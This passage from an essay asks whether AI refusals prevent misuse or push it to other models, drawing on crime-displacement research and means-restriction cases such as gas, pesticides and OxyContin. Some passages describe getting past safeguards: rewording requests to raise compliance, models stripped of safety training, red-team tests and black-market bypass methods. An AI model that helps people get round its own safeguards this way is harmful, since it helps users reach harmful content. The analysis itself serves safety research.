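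This works only if A and B measure harm. If researchers count requests or users instead, *q* drops out and the WDQ becomes −0.67, whether the substitute halves the harm or increases it by half. AI companies can see requests, but the losses appear in bank and police records, and a victim rarely knows which model, if any, wrote the messages.

An unaffected control is also harder to find for AI misuse than for streets. A gang that moves to an uncensored model to write romance scams can write its fake rental listings there too, so C may also change. The gang might also switch from romance scams to rental scams, and the displaced harm would then appear in the control. A harm committed by different people would be a safer control, provided it responds to the same outside events, such as a recession or a better generation of models.

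### A buffer without distance

In a city, the buffer where researchers look for displaced crime is usually the next few streets. Online, almost everything is equally near, so researchers have to define the buffer by how similar a substitute's help is and how familiar the substitute is to the people who need it. For most refused users, the nearest substitute is probably another familiar chatbot, followed by open-weight models on a website, downloaded models and paid criminal services. The order depends on the group, since a malware author, for example, may have been running a model at home for years.

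It would make sense to measure each kind of substitute separately, because a single buffer containing the rest of the internet would repeat the Minneapolis problem on a much larger scale. Researchers should also choose the buffer before the rules change. Some AI service is always growing quickly, and researchers who chose the buffer afterwards would be tempted to treat that growth as displacement.

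Sometimes the nearest substitute is obvious. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) discusses Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, which banned deepfakes of real people. Investigators then reportedly found that about 5,000 deepfake models had moved to Hugging Face, a likely place to look because it hosts the same kinds of file. But people may also have kept copies on their own computers or shared them privately, where no one can count them. The number of files is also a poor measure of harm, because people may use a file to make anywhere from zero to thousands of images.

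### What refusal rates and attack tests measure

AI developers and outside testers more often report a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, describes a pilot that put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models fully refused in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it, so the refusal rate depends partly on what the grader counts as a refusal.

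The refusal rate also depends on the questions. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Changing the wording around a request without changing its technical content moved compliance from 17 to 42 percent. A refusal rate is therefore an average over the mix of requests the testers chose. To estimate harm from it, one would need to know what real offenders ask, how often they try again, and how much each answer would help them.

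Hadley's pilot measured more than refusal rates. It compared answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time, and about a third of the responses gave real help beyond that. But people can also turn to other models. The sample included two models whose safety training third parties had removed, and one of them complied with every request, including those the other models refused, though it may have been less capable.

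Another problem with counting refusals in everyday use is that the count falls by the same amount whether would-be offenders give up or switch to another model.

Resistance to attack is the other common measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a procedure in which a hired "red team" tries to get past a model's safeguards, and the developer records how many harmful requests each member gets the model to fulfil in a given time. A separate group estimates how much time account bans would add. These tests help estimate *b*, but they don't measure *s* or *q*, which determine how much harm even an unbeatable safeguard would prevent.

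The same safety case then estimates the model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people would do with other tools if it had never been released. Marginal risk is easy to confuse with the harm that the safeguards prevent. Suppose people would do 100 units of harm a year if the model had no safeguards, 40 units with its safeguards, and 30 units if it had never been released. The marginal risk is 10 units (40 minus 30), and the safeguards prevent 60 units (100 minus 40).

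Now suppose a rival releases a capable uncensored model. People whom the safeguards block can do more harm elsewhere, so harm rises to 70 units, both with the safeguards and in the case where the first model doesn't exist. Harm without the safeguards stays at 100. The first model's marginal risk has fallen to zero, but its safeguards now prevent only 30 units of harm instead of 60. A developer that reports only marginal risk would show an improvement even though total harm had risen.

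### Learning from changes in the rules

Researchers can measure displacement better when rules change for some people before others. Suppose one company tightens its rules on scam messages in March and a second does so in September. Between those months, the second company's users are probably a buffer, because people refused by the first company are likely to go there. Using them as a control would count displacement as success, just as comparing a policed street with the one next door can. A safer control would be a type of harm, or a language, for which neither company changed its rules.

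A developer could also apply a stricter filter to a random half of its accounts, at least for minor harms where it is defensible to leave the other half on the existing filter. That would show who leaves and who comes back. Kireyev's comparison of chat logs relied on similar chance variation in refusals, but the logs couldn't show what users did elsewhere. In such an experiment, anyone with several accounts could use whichever one had the looser filter, which would make the stricter filter seem less effective than it would be if everyone had it.

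In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for displacement after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, announced it was closing because a service provider had dropped it.

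The researchers used a request board on the forum 4chan and two other websites as the buffer, leaving the two websites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. They tracked weekly activity on all three from November 2024 to September 2025. The control was a synthetic control, a blend of other pornographic categories on the same sites, fitted to match deepfake activity before the events. If the events had suppressed deepfakes, deepfake activity should have dropped below the blend. It stayed at or above the blend on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

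This is good evidence against a general collapse in deepfake sharing, but weaker evidence of how much moved. A displacement quotient would need the activity that MrDeepfakes lost as well as what the other sites gained. On one site the increase began before either event, so the closure can't have caused the early part of it. Some of the growth may also reflect better image generators, which would increase deepfakes but not the other categories, so a control built from those categories can't remove this effect. The study also concerns a website's closure and a new law, and people who lose a community of fellow users may react differently from people whose chatbot refuses a request. The dispute over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot built into X, offers a natural experiment closer to a refusal.

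### Following people and prices

AI companies could learn more about displacement by matching scrambled versions of users' email addresses, phone numbers or payment details to see how many accounts that one company banned turned up at another. A trusted third party could do the matching and publish only totals, to protect the privacy of the many refused users who have done nothing wrong.

Linking records across chatbot providers would give a minimum estimate of displacement. The records would show a fraudster moving from one big chatbot to another with the same credit card, but would miss one who buys a new phone number or runs a model at home. Careful offenders are probably more likely to be missed, and perhaps also more likely to be among those who do the most harm.

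Prices might reveal some of this hidden movement. Much of the cybercrime economy sells ready-made services (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*), and sellers have to advertise. *An Example Safety Case* already treats price as a warning signal. When a novice can afford a black-market method of bypassing the safeguards, its hypothetical developer buys that method.

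The more useful price for measuring displacement is that of a substitute, such as a subscription to an uncensored model. If a big developer tightens its rules and refused users look for substitutes, both the price and the sales of substitutes should rise, at least until more sellers enter the market. If sales rise while the price falls, substitutes have probably become easier to supply, perhaps because someone has released a better open-weight model. Researchers need sales figures as well as prices to tell these cases apart, but they can usually see only advertised prices.

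The price of getting past a safeguard is just as ambiguous. Few people would pay $500 for that if $50 bought equally good help elsewhere, so a better substitute can lower the price even when the safeguard hasn't weakened. Someone who downloads a free model never enters the market, so a stable price after a rule change might mean that nobody went elsewhere or that everybody switched to something free.

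### Trials with the substitutes left in

A randomised trial could measure *q* more directly. Every participant would have the search engines, open-weight models and other tools available to someone who has been refused. One group would also get the refusing model, and another would get a version that helps with everything. The difference between these two groups' results would measure how much the refusals reduced success at the task. A third group would have only the substitutes, to represent people who leave after the first refusal. Dividing its results by those of the fully helped group would give an estimate of *q*.

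Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran part of such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet but no AI models. The other half had both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

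Those numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. The people with models got further on most of the intermediate steps, and a statistical analysis of all the tasks together estimated that they were 1.42 times as likely as the internet group to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Inverting that ratio makes the internet about 0.7 times as useful as the models, with a range from 0.38 to 1.35. If success at the tasks stood in for harm, and everyone who was refused carried on with the internet, refusals would prevent most of the harm at a *q* of 0.38 and increase it at a *q* of 1.35.

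*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger difference for work done on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, which would put *q* at about 0.24 if accuracy stood in for harm. So the answer depends heavily on whether the test covers computer work or laboratory work. Safeguards may have made little difference to the novices with AI models, 89.6 percent of whom said they had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse.

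Neither comparison isolates the effect of refusing. Hong and colleagues had no group with a model that refused. They also blocked the internet group from using AI models, the substitute that a refused person would probably try first. Letting that group use open-weight models would presumably bring *q* closer to 1. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and both the leading models and their substitutes have improved since then.

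Even the full version of the trial would provide little evidence about *s*, because volunteers who sign up for eight weeks of laboratory work are unlikely to give up as easily as someone acting on a passing grudge. If full help let 10 percent of novices finish and refusals cut that to 5 percent, the trial would also need more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

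## What crime-prevention studies have found

Researchers have looked for displacement after well over a hundred crime-prevention projects. Most of the time they don't find it, and when they do, it usually offsets only part of the reduction in crime. A very large experiment in Bogotá suggests otherwise, at least for property crime. Nearly all the evidence concerns streets and buildings, so only some of it applies to people who misuse AI.

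### Locks, cameras and street closures

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime to make it harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of these evaluations, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Many covered more than one area or type of crime, so together they produced 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations, diffusion in 27 percent, and neither in almost half.

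The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks the results down by type, although its figures add up to 572.

| What might change | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
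| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement and diffusion are tied overall because of the first row, which covers nearby places. Evaluators found diffusion more often than displacement there, but they found displacement more often for every other type. Those four rows combined show displacement in 28 percent of examinations and diffusion in 17 percent. A fraudster who replaces a refusing chatbot with a downloaded model is changing tactics, a type of displacement that evaluators examined only 49 times.

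Some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. Displacement was found most often for changes of time, but with 11 cases out of 31, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because one evaluation often supplied several observations.

The 26 percent is a share of examinations, not the share of offenders who go elsewhere. A project in which one burglar in fifty moved to the next street could count the same as one in which they all did. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and readers should treat the results as a general guide. The figure is therefore not an estimate of *s*, the share of refused people who use a substitute, or of how much harm they do with it.

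For 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers had enough data to compare displacement with the crime prevented, using the weighted displacement quotient. When crime moved to nearby places, the amount that moved was on average less than the project had prevented, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement. The sample is small, and the comparisons covered only displacement to other places. A 2012 update by Johnson and colleagues used a different statistic and again found diffusion just as likely as spatial displacement.

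Two reviews from the 1990s had reached similar conclusions. John Eck found in 1993 that 30 of 33 studies reported no displacement or less displacement than gain, while three reported a substantial amount. Hesseling found no displacement in 22 of 55 studies, and six of those 22 reported diffusion. The other 60 percent of his studies found at least some displacement, compared with 26 percent of observations in Guerette and Bowers' review. Most of that gap could come from what the reviews counted. If a study looked in six places and found displacement in one, Hesseling would count one study with displacement, while Guerette and Bowers would count one observation with displacement and five without. Neither of the early reviews searched the literature systematically, so their samples may also be skewed.

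### Policing a few streets

Police operations, unlike locks and cameras, can put offenders in jail as well as deter them. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reviewed 44 studies of patrols, crackdowns and other operations confined to a small area. Evaluators reported no spatial displacement in 55 percent of the studies and some in 39 percent. They reported benefits spreading to nearby areas in 43 percent and no such spread in 5 percent, and in most of the rest they had not looked for it.

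Sixteen of the studies had crime counts for the policed area, a surrounding area and a control area. Because some reported several results, the researchers ran their analysis once with each study's largest effect and once with its smallest. With the results converted into percentages, crime in the policed areas fell by about 28 percent relative to the controls in the first analysis and 13 percent in the second. In the surrounding areas it fell by about 12 percent and 4 percent, respectively. The 4 percent fall could be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 5 percent.

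A 5 percent rise in crime in the surrounding area could outweigh the crimes prevented on the few streets that police target, because the surrounding area is often much larger. Suppose the targeted streets had 100 crimes and the area around them had 400. A 13 percent fall on the targeted streets would prevent 13 crimes, and a 5 percent rise around them would add 20. The pooled results make displacement on that scale unlikely but don't quite rule it out.

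Results also varied by type of policing. Problem-oriented policing, in which officers study a recurring problem and design a response to it, tended to be followed by less crime in the surrounding areas, although this could be chance too. Simply adding officers was followed by no overall change in those areas.

Weisburd and Green had called for separate studies of displacement, and in 2006 David Weisburd and colleagues published one from Jersey City, New Jersey. Police cracked down on street markets for drugs and prostitution while the researchers monitored two nearby areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports signs of diffusion in both areas, where general disorder also fell.

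Offenders said in interviews that they had not started again elsewhere partly because it was dangerous to work in an area that other offenders controlled. Such interviews are rare. In 2014, reviewers knew of only one other study that had asked offenders whether a crackdown had moved them, the one of the women working in Finsbury Park. Both studies concern street markets, where sellers who move, unlike burglars, also have to find new customers.

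The Jersey City results match the larger literature on hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets or addresses with the most crime. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, found 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. In studies that measured effects on nearby areas, the benefits tended to spread there. *Hot spots policing* (2018, updated 2021), a summary of this review by Britain's College of Policing, adds that only one study reported statistically significant displacement.

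That is less impressive than it sounds, because several studies in the review never measured displacement, including the original Minneapolis experiment and an evaluation of raids on crack houses in Kansas City. Others had mixed results within a single project. When police targeted three drug locations in St. Louis, some of the trouble at one moved to surrounding addresses, but there was neither displacement nor diffusion of benefits at the other two.

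Later work suggests that hot-spot policing reduces crime more than previously estimated. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime* (2026) argues that the usual measure of effect size is misleading for places, and estimates a 16 percent reduction in crime with a better one. It would take more displacement to cancel out this larger reduction.

Studies of other kinds of projects have found similar results. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, combined studies of policing aimed at problems such as vandalism and public drinking, and found reductions in crime that spilled over into surrounding areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of larger areas, which offenders would have to travel further to leave, and concludes that displacement is not common there either. An evaluation of the New Deal for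 Communities, a British neighbourhood renewal programme, looked at crime in 383 buffer zones and found signs that the benefits had spread in 23 percent of them and signs of displacement in 2 percent.

### The Bogotá experiment

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 test of the consensus in Bogotá that was much larger than any earlier study. The experiment randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but some of it appeared to move nearby. Overall, the experiment found no meaningful fall in crime and ruled out a total reduction of more than 2 percent.

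An earlier draft (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that police raised their time on 756 stretches of street from about 92 minutes a day to 169, without adding officers. The researchers then tracked reported crime on almost 78,000 other stretches within 250 metres. They also surveyed about 24,000 residents, partly to check that the patrols hadn't merely changed how much crime people reported.

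They estimated that the measures prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets and that crime in the whole city rose by about 800, or 2 percent, though the range around the citywide figure includes zero. If both estimates were exact, there would have been about 900 extra crimes nearby. Preventing 100 crimes could not have displaced 900 unless the disruption made offenders commit far more crimes than before, so much of the apparent increase is probably chance. The upper limit on the total gain is a firmer result, and it is evidence against the expectation that benefits would spread.

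Property and violent crime also responded differently in the experiment. Across treated and nearby streets combined, the researchers estimated 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. The difference between these two figures is statistically significant, though neither figure is significant alone. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move elsewhere than crimes of passion.

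Some other studies they cite fit this explanation. Drug traffickers in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. When police in India set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, the drivers still had to get home, so they took other roads. A large trial of intensive policing in Medellín, Colombia, found small direct effects and no sign that benefits spread. By contrast, natural experiments with round-the-clock police guards in London and Buenos Aires found no displacement to other areas.

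The Bogotá study is one experiment against dozens of other studies, but CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing research, rates it as very rigorous, with mixed effects. Blattman and colleagues argue that the earlier studies were mostly too small to detect harmful spillovers. The median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some studies looked for spillovers only one or two blocks away or counted crimes only after the extra policing had ended. But of the nine studies with more than 15 control units, six found signs of diffusion and three found signs of displacement.

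The disagreement may partly reflect how well the policing worked. Bowers and colleagues found diffusion most clearly where crime had fallen in the policed area, and in Bogotá crime barely fell. Offenders who see slightly more patrols may just wait or walk around the corner. If a familiar spot becomes unusable, they may conclude that the whole district has become risky. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess that the studies were not designed to test.

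### When evaluators find nothing

An evaluation that finds no displacement usually shows that one kind of crime did not visibly rise in one nearby area over a few months. Nearly half the examinations of displacement in Guerette and Bowers' review concerned crime moving to another place, and only 5 percent concerned crime moving to another time. Evaluators may also miss offenders switching to other crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the examples of internet fraud, which is hard to detect, and shoplifting, which shops seldom report.

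A short follow-up can miss displacement even when researchers are looking for the right kind. In a 2004 time-series study of alley gates by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield, burglars began coming in through the front more often, but not straight away. Burglary in the area still fell substantially.

Evaluators can also report displacement that didn't happen. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, people claimed that the trade had moved to another drug market. But that market was smaller and sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers were there. Since half of the studies in Bowers and colleagues' review mostly hadn't examined diffusion of benefits, some benefits have probably gone uncounted, as has some displacement.

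The evidence is good enough to conclude that blocked crime does not always reappear elsewhere. If it always reappeared in the same amount, prevention projects could not have produced so many net reductions, and crime near them would have risen much more consistently. The evidence is much weaker on how many offenders moved, particularly to a different method or crime.

### What carries over to AI

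Street offenders stop partly because they know only some of the alternatives and because learning a new method takes effort. Neither reason depends on geography, so both should also apply to people whom a chatbot refuses. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell greatly and researchers found no increase in a range of crimes that the fraudsters might have tried instead. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robbers did not turn to banks. These cases are encouraging for AI developers because the offenders wanted money and so had a strong reason to look for other ways to get it.

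Other obstacles largely disappear online. A burglar who leaves his own neighbourhood has to travel, and he doesn't know which houses are empty or how to get away. Someone who switches chatbots has neither problem. Territorial rivalry matters even less. Jersey City's dealers stayed put partly because other dealers would have fought them for the next corner, but the seller of an uncensored model wants as many customers as possible.

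Favourable results on displacement to nearby places make up much of the criminological evidence. Offenders often didn't move even a few streets away, but their reasons mostly don't apply to opening another browser tab. Results on changes of tactic, target and offence are more relevant to AI refusals, but they are scarcer and less favourable.

Criminologists also attribute low rates of displacement to the scarcity of good places for crime. A busy station or a well-known drug corner has features that the next street lacks, so an offender who loses it may have nowhere comparable to go. Whether suitable AI models are similarly scarce depends on the task. Many models can write a passable phishing email, so someone refused by one can turn to another. A refusal is more likely to prevent misuse when only one or two models can help with a difficult step in an attack. The comparison with places becomes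 weaker over time because other AI models keep improving, whereas a street rarely becomes a better place for pickpockets each year.

Another difference is that police can arrest offenders, while a refusal leaves them free to try elsewhere. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that arrests could explain some of the diffusion in policing studies, since taking offenders off the streets would also reduce crime nearby. However, locks and cameras mostly don't remove offenders either, and Guerette and Bowers still found diffusion about as often as displacement, so arrests are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

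The contrast between property and violent crime in Bogotá probably applies to AI refusals too, because it concerns offenders' motives, so refusals should displace more fraud than impulsive harassment. Displacement is likely to be more common than the street studies suggest where several models can do the same task. It is likely to be closer to what those studies found where the alternatives take real skill to use.

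The Bogotá results also show that displacement can be hard to detect when it is spread across many places. The estimated increase in crime on each nearby street was tiny, and it mattered only because there were tens of thousands of streets. Suppose a developer's new rule sends a thousand fraudsters to thirty other services in equal numbers. Each service would gain about 33 of them, too few for a large one to notice, and researchers who checked the services one at a time could find no displacement at any of them.

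## Closing one source while others stay open: gas, opioids and online markets

A refusal withholds one means of doing harm and leaves the others available, whereas a police patrol makes a street riskier for many crimes at once. Closer parallels come from public health and cybercrime, where governments, companies and police have removed a poison, altered a pill or seized a website while alternatives remained.

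### Domestic gas in Britain

In 1963 the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide, and 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales were by gas. The industry gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that suicides by gas had almost ceased by 1975. Total suicides per year fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over the same period, while suicides in most other European countries kept increasing.

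These figures give a rough idea of how many people turned to another method. Gas accounted for 40 percent of the 5,714 deaths in 1963, or about 2,290, which leaves about 3,420 by other methods. Nearly all of the 3,693 deaths in 1975 were by other methods, so those had risen by about 270. If all the extra deaths were displaced from gas, displacement offset about 12 percent of the fall in gas deaths.

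That estimate assumes that deaths by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age group and both sexes as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell. Kreitman also found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups. Some people in those groups may have switched methods, or suicide may have been rising for unrelated reasons.

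Unemployment is one possible explanation for the rise in suicides by other methods. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. Two series that both rise over time will often correlate strongly, so this is only modest evidence that unemployment was a cause. Scotland and the Netherlands also removed carbon monoxide from domestic gas, with less apparent benefit. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, conclude that other kinds of suicide happened to be rising there at the time and masked the effect.

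Clarke and Mayhew concluded that blocking an opportunity for crime need not cause displacement, even when people are deeply motivated. In their account, suicide depends on weakened moral restraints and on access to a method the person finds neither too difficult nor repugnant. Many suicidal crises also pass, and someone who survives one may never have another. The British figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people with a strong enough motive always find another way to act on it.

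### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world in 1995, at about 47 per 100,000 people, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. Pesticides accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the deaths. The government banned the most dangerous products in stages over the following decades, but farmers could still buy others. The bans are therefore a closer parallel to an AI refusal than the British case, in which the whole gas supply became safer.

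*Suicide prevention through means restriction* covers three pesticides that Sri Lanka phased out between 2008 and 2011. It uses police records to project suicide rates from the 2001–10 trend and compares the projection with the actual rates. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than projected (95 percent interval 574 to 1,389).

| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 | Change |
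|---|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 | −4.3 |
| By other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | +0.2 |
| All | 18.3 | 14.3 | −4.0 |

The rise in suicides by other methods was about 5 percent of the fall in pesticide suicides. There was no control country, so other changes, such as better hospital care, may have contributed to the fall. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* covers a longer period and also finds only limited evidence that people switched methods. It attributes part of the large fall among young men and older women to the bans, but the rate among young women remained high.

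Many people still harmed themselves after Sri Lanka banned highly hazardous pesticides, but they died less often. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients admitted to hospital for deliberate self-poisoning. After the bans, the share of poisonings that involved pesticides fell by 18 percent, and the share of pesticide patients who died fell by 67 percent. If the number of patients had stayed level, the two changes together would have cut pesticide deaths by about 73 percent, compared with 18 percent from the first change alone.

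Bans on low-toxicity pesticides, however, were not associated with fewer self-poisonings, and the death rate among patients went up. The most likely explanation is that some people switched to something more dangerous. So a ban can lower or raise the relative harm of the substitute (*q* in the earlier formula), depending on whether it removes the most dangerous option or a safer one.

### OxyContin and heroin

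OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, designed to release its dose over twelve hours. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush but gave the same pain relief to patients who swallowed the pills whole. Like an AI refusal, the change was meant to stop one kind of use without affecting others. Heroin and other companies' oxycodone remained available.

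Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014, according to a national survey. Heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same years, after changing little in the previous decade.

The timing alone can't show that one caused the other, because states were also cracking down on opioid prescribing. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states. If the new pill pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Their basic equation was

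Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × Mₛ + εₛₜ

where Yₛₜ is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* and year *t*, and Mₛ is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change. The term αₛ absorbs lasting differences between states, γₜ absorbs whatever happened nationwide in a given year, and εₛₜ is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. That leaves δₜ to show how strongly earlier OxyContin misuse predicts heroin deaths in each year, relative to 2009.

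Before 2010, δₜ was close to zero, meaning that states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had no more heroin deaths than others, and their heroin deaths were growing no faster. δₜ rose in 2011 and kept rising. The researchers estimate that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or about three more in 2013 for every thousand people who stopped misusing OxyContin. Extrapolated to the whole country, this estimate implies that the new pill could account for as much as 80 percent of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The pill had no net effect on total overdose deaths.

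Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same conclusion from monthly data. They used a statistical procedure to find the month in which each trend changed. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing the next month. None of the seven other opioids that the US Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a similar downturn, which makes a general crackdown a less likely cause. Heroin deaths rose most in states where both oxycodone use and heroin deaths had already been high, so people seem to have switched more where heroin was easier to get. Evans and colleagues estimate that one more person died from heroin for each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

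Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes, only 3 percent of whom said they had stopped taking drugs altogether. Thirty-three percent said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had switched to heroin. The sample is small, and because it includes only people whose problem was serious enough to need treatment, it probably understates how many casual users stopped.

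Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, argue that earlier researchers had overlooked generic oxycodone, the closest substitute for OxyContin. Purdue had lost its patent in 2004. Federal records of every pain pill sold, later opened by a court order, showed that OxyContin made up only 3 percent of oxycodone pills from 2006 to 2012, or closer to 20 percent after adjusting for its higher doses. In metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone replaced an estimated 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in places where people had used a lot of generic oxycodone, and OxyContin use did not predict the rise. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of their equations, they got the same result as the earlier researchers.

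Alpert and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by controlling for the misuse of prescription painkillers in general, and OxyContin misuse still predicted the rise in heroin deaths. But that control combines generic oxycodone with every other painkiller, so it may not fully answer the objection. Zhang and Guth's account also can't easily explain why heroin deaths began rising a month after the switch. Their own estimates show no significant increase until 2012.

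Both sides agree that the new pill saved no lives overall, but they disagree about where its users went. If Zhang and Guth are right, most made the easiest switch, to a nearly identical pill from another company, and a researcher who looked only for a switch to heroin would have missed it.

The longer-term results were worse. When the first studies appeared, Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might still help by reducing the number of people who started misusing opioids. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found no sign of this. First-time admissions for heroin treatment rose faster in the states the new pill had affected most.

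Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, began to follow the same pattern in 2013. By 2017, a state with one standard deviation more earlier OxyContin misuse had 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 people from overdoses of any drug than it otherwise would have. Powell and Pacula argue that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and dealers responded by mixing in fentanyl, which was cheap and far more potent. Fentanyl then spread to other drugs, and cocaine deaths rose too. If generic oxycodone was the real cause, as Zhang and Guth believe, part of this increase may have a different explanation.

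On these estimates, harm after the change roughly equaled the original harm for the first three years and then exceeded it. A study would have found that the policy achieved nothing if it ended in 2013, and that the policy made things worse if it ended in 2017.

### Drug markets on the dark web

Dealers also moved when police closed the websites they sold on. Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first modern marketplace on the dark web, which people reach with software that hides their location. Its vendors sold mostly drugs, for bitcoin. The FBI shut it down in October 2013, arrested its founder and seized $32 million in bitcoin.

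Six other marketplaces were already open, and many of Silk Road's dealers were selling on them, according to *Online Black-Markets*. Dealers could prove their identity on a new site with the same cryptographic signature they had used on the old one, so they kept their reputations. They also did not face the territorial rivalry that had kept Jersey City's street dealers in place, and they could work in several markets at once.

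The people who ran the marketplaces adapted too. *Dark Web Marketplaces and COVID-19* reports that new marketplaces appeared quickly after Silk Road closed and offered more privacy and security, including escrow services, which hold a buyer's money during a sale. Buyers and dealers had reason to be ready to move because they faced threats from administrators as well as police. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* describes how some administrators closed their own sites and disappeared with their users' money.

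In a 2017 study, David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni examined a larger crackdown, Operation Onymous, in which police seized several marketplaces in November 2014. They found that many dealers retired soon afterwards, but that the effect was limited in time and scope and prices did not rise. If demand had stayed the same and supply had fallen, prices should have risen, so either other dealers made up the lost supply or buyers left as well.

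Over the longer run the trade grew. *Nonmedical prescription psychiatric drug use and the darknet* cites an estimate of $100 million a year in drug sales in 2015 and a later one of about $170 million. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* reports that the share of Global Drug Survey respondents who got at least some of their drugs this way rose from 4.7 percent in 2014 to 15 percent in 2020. The trade might have grown faster without the closures, so these figures don't show that the closures had no effect. Police also closed a news site that had helped buyers find markets, and Reddit closed a forum that had done the same. Losing these guides may have deterred newcomers more than experienced buyers.

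Police once used displacement to their advantage. When they seized the marketplace AlphaBay, many of its users moved to another, Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*). A trap like this only works if police can predict where people will go and control that place when they arrive.

### Attacks for hire

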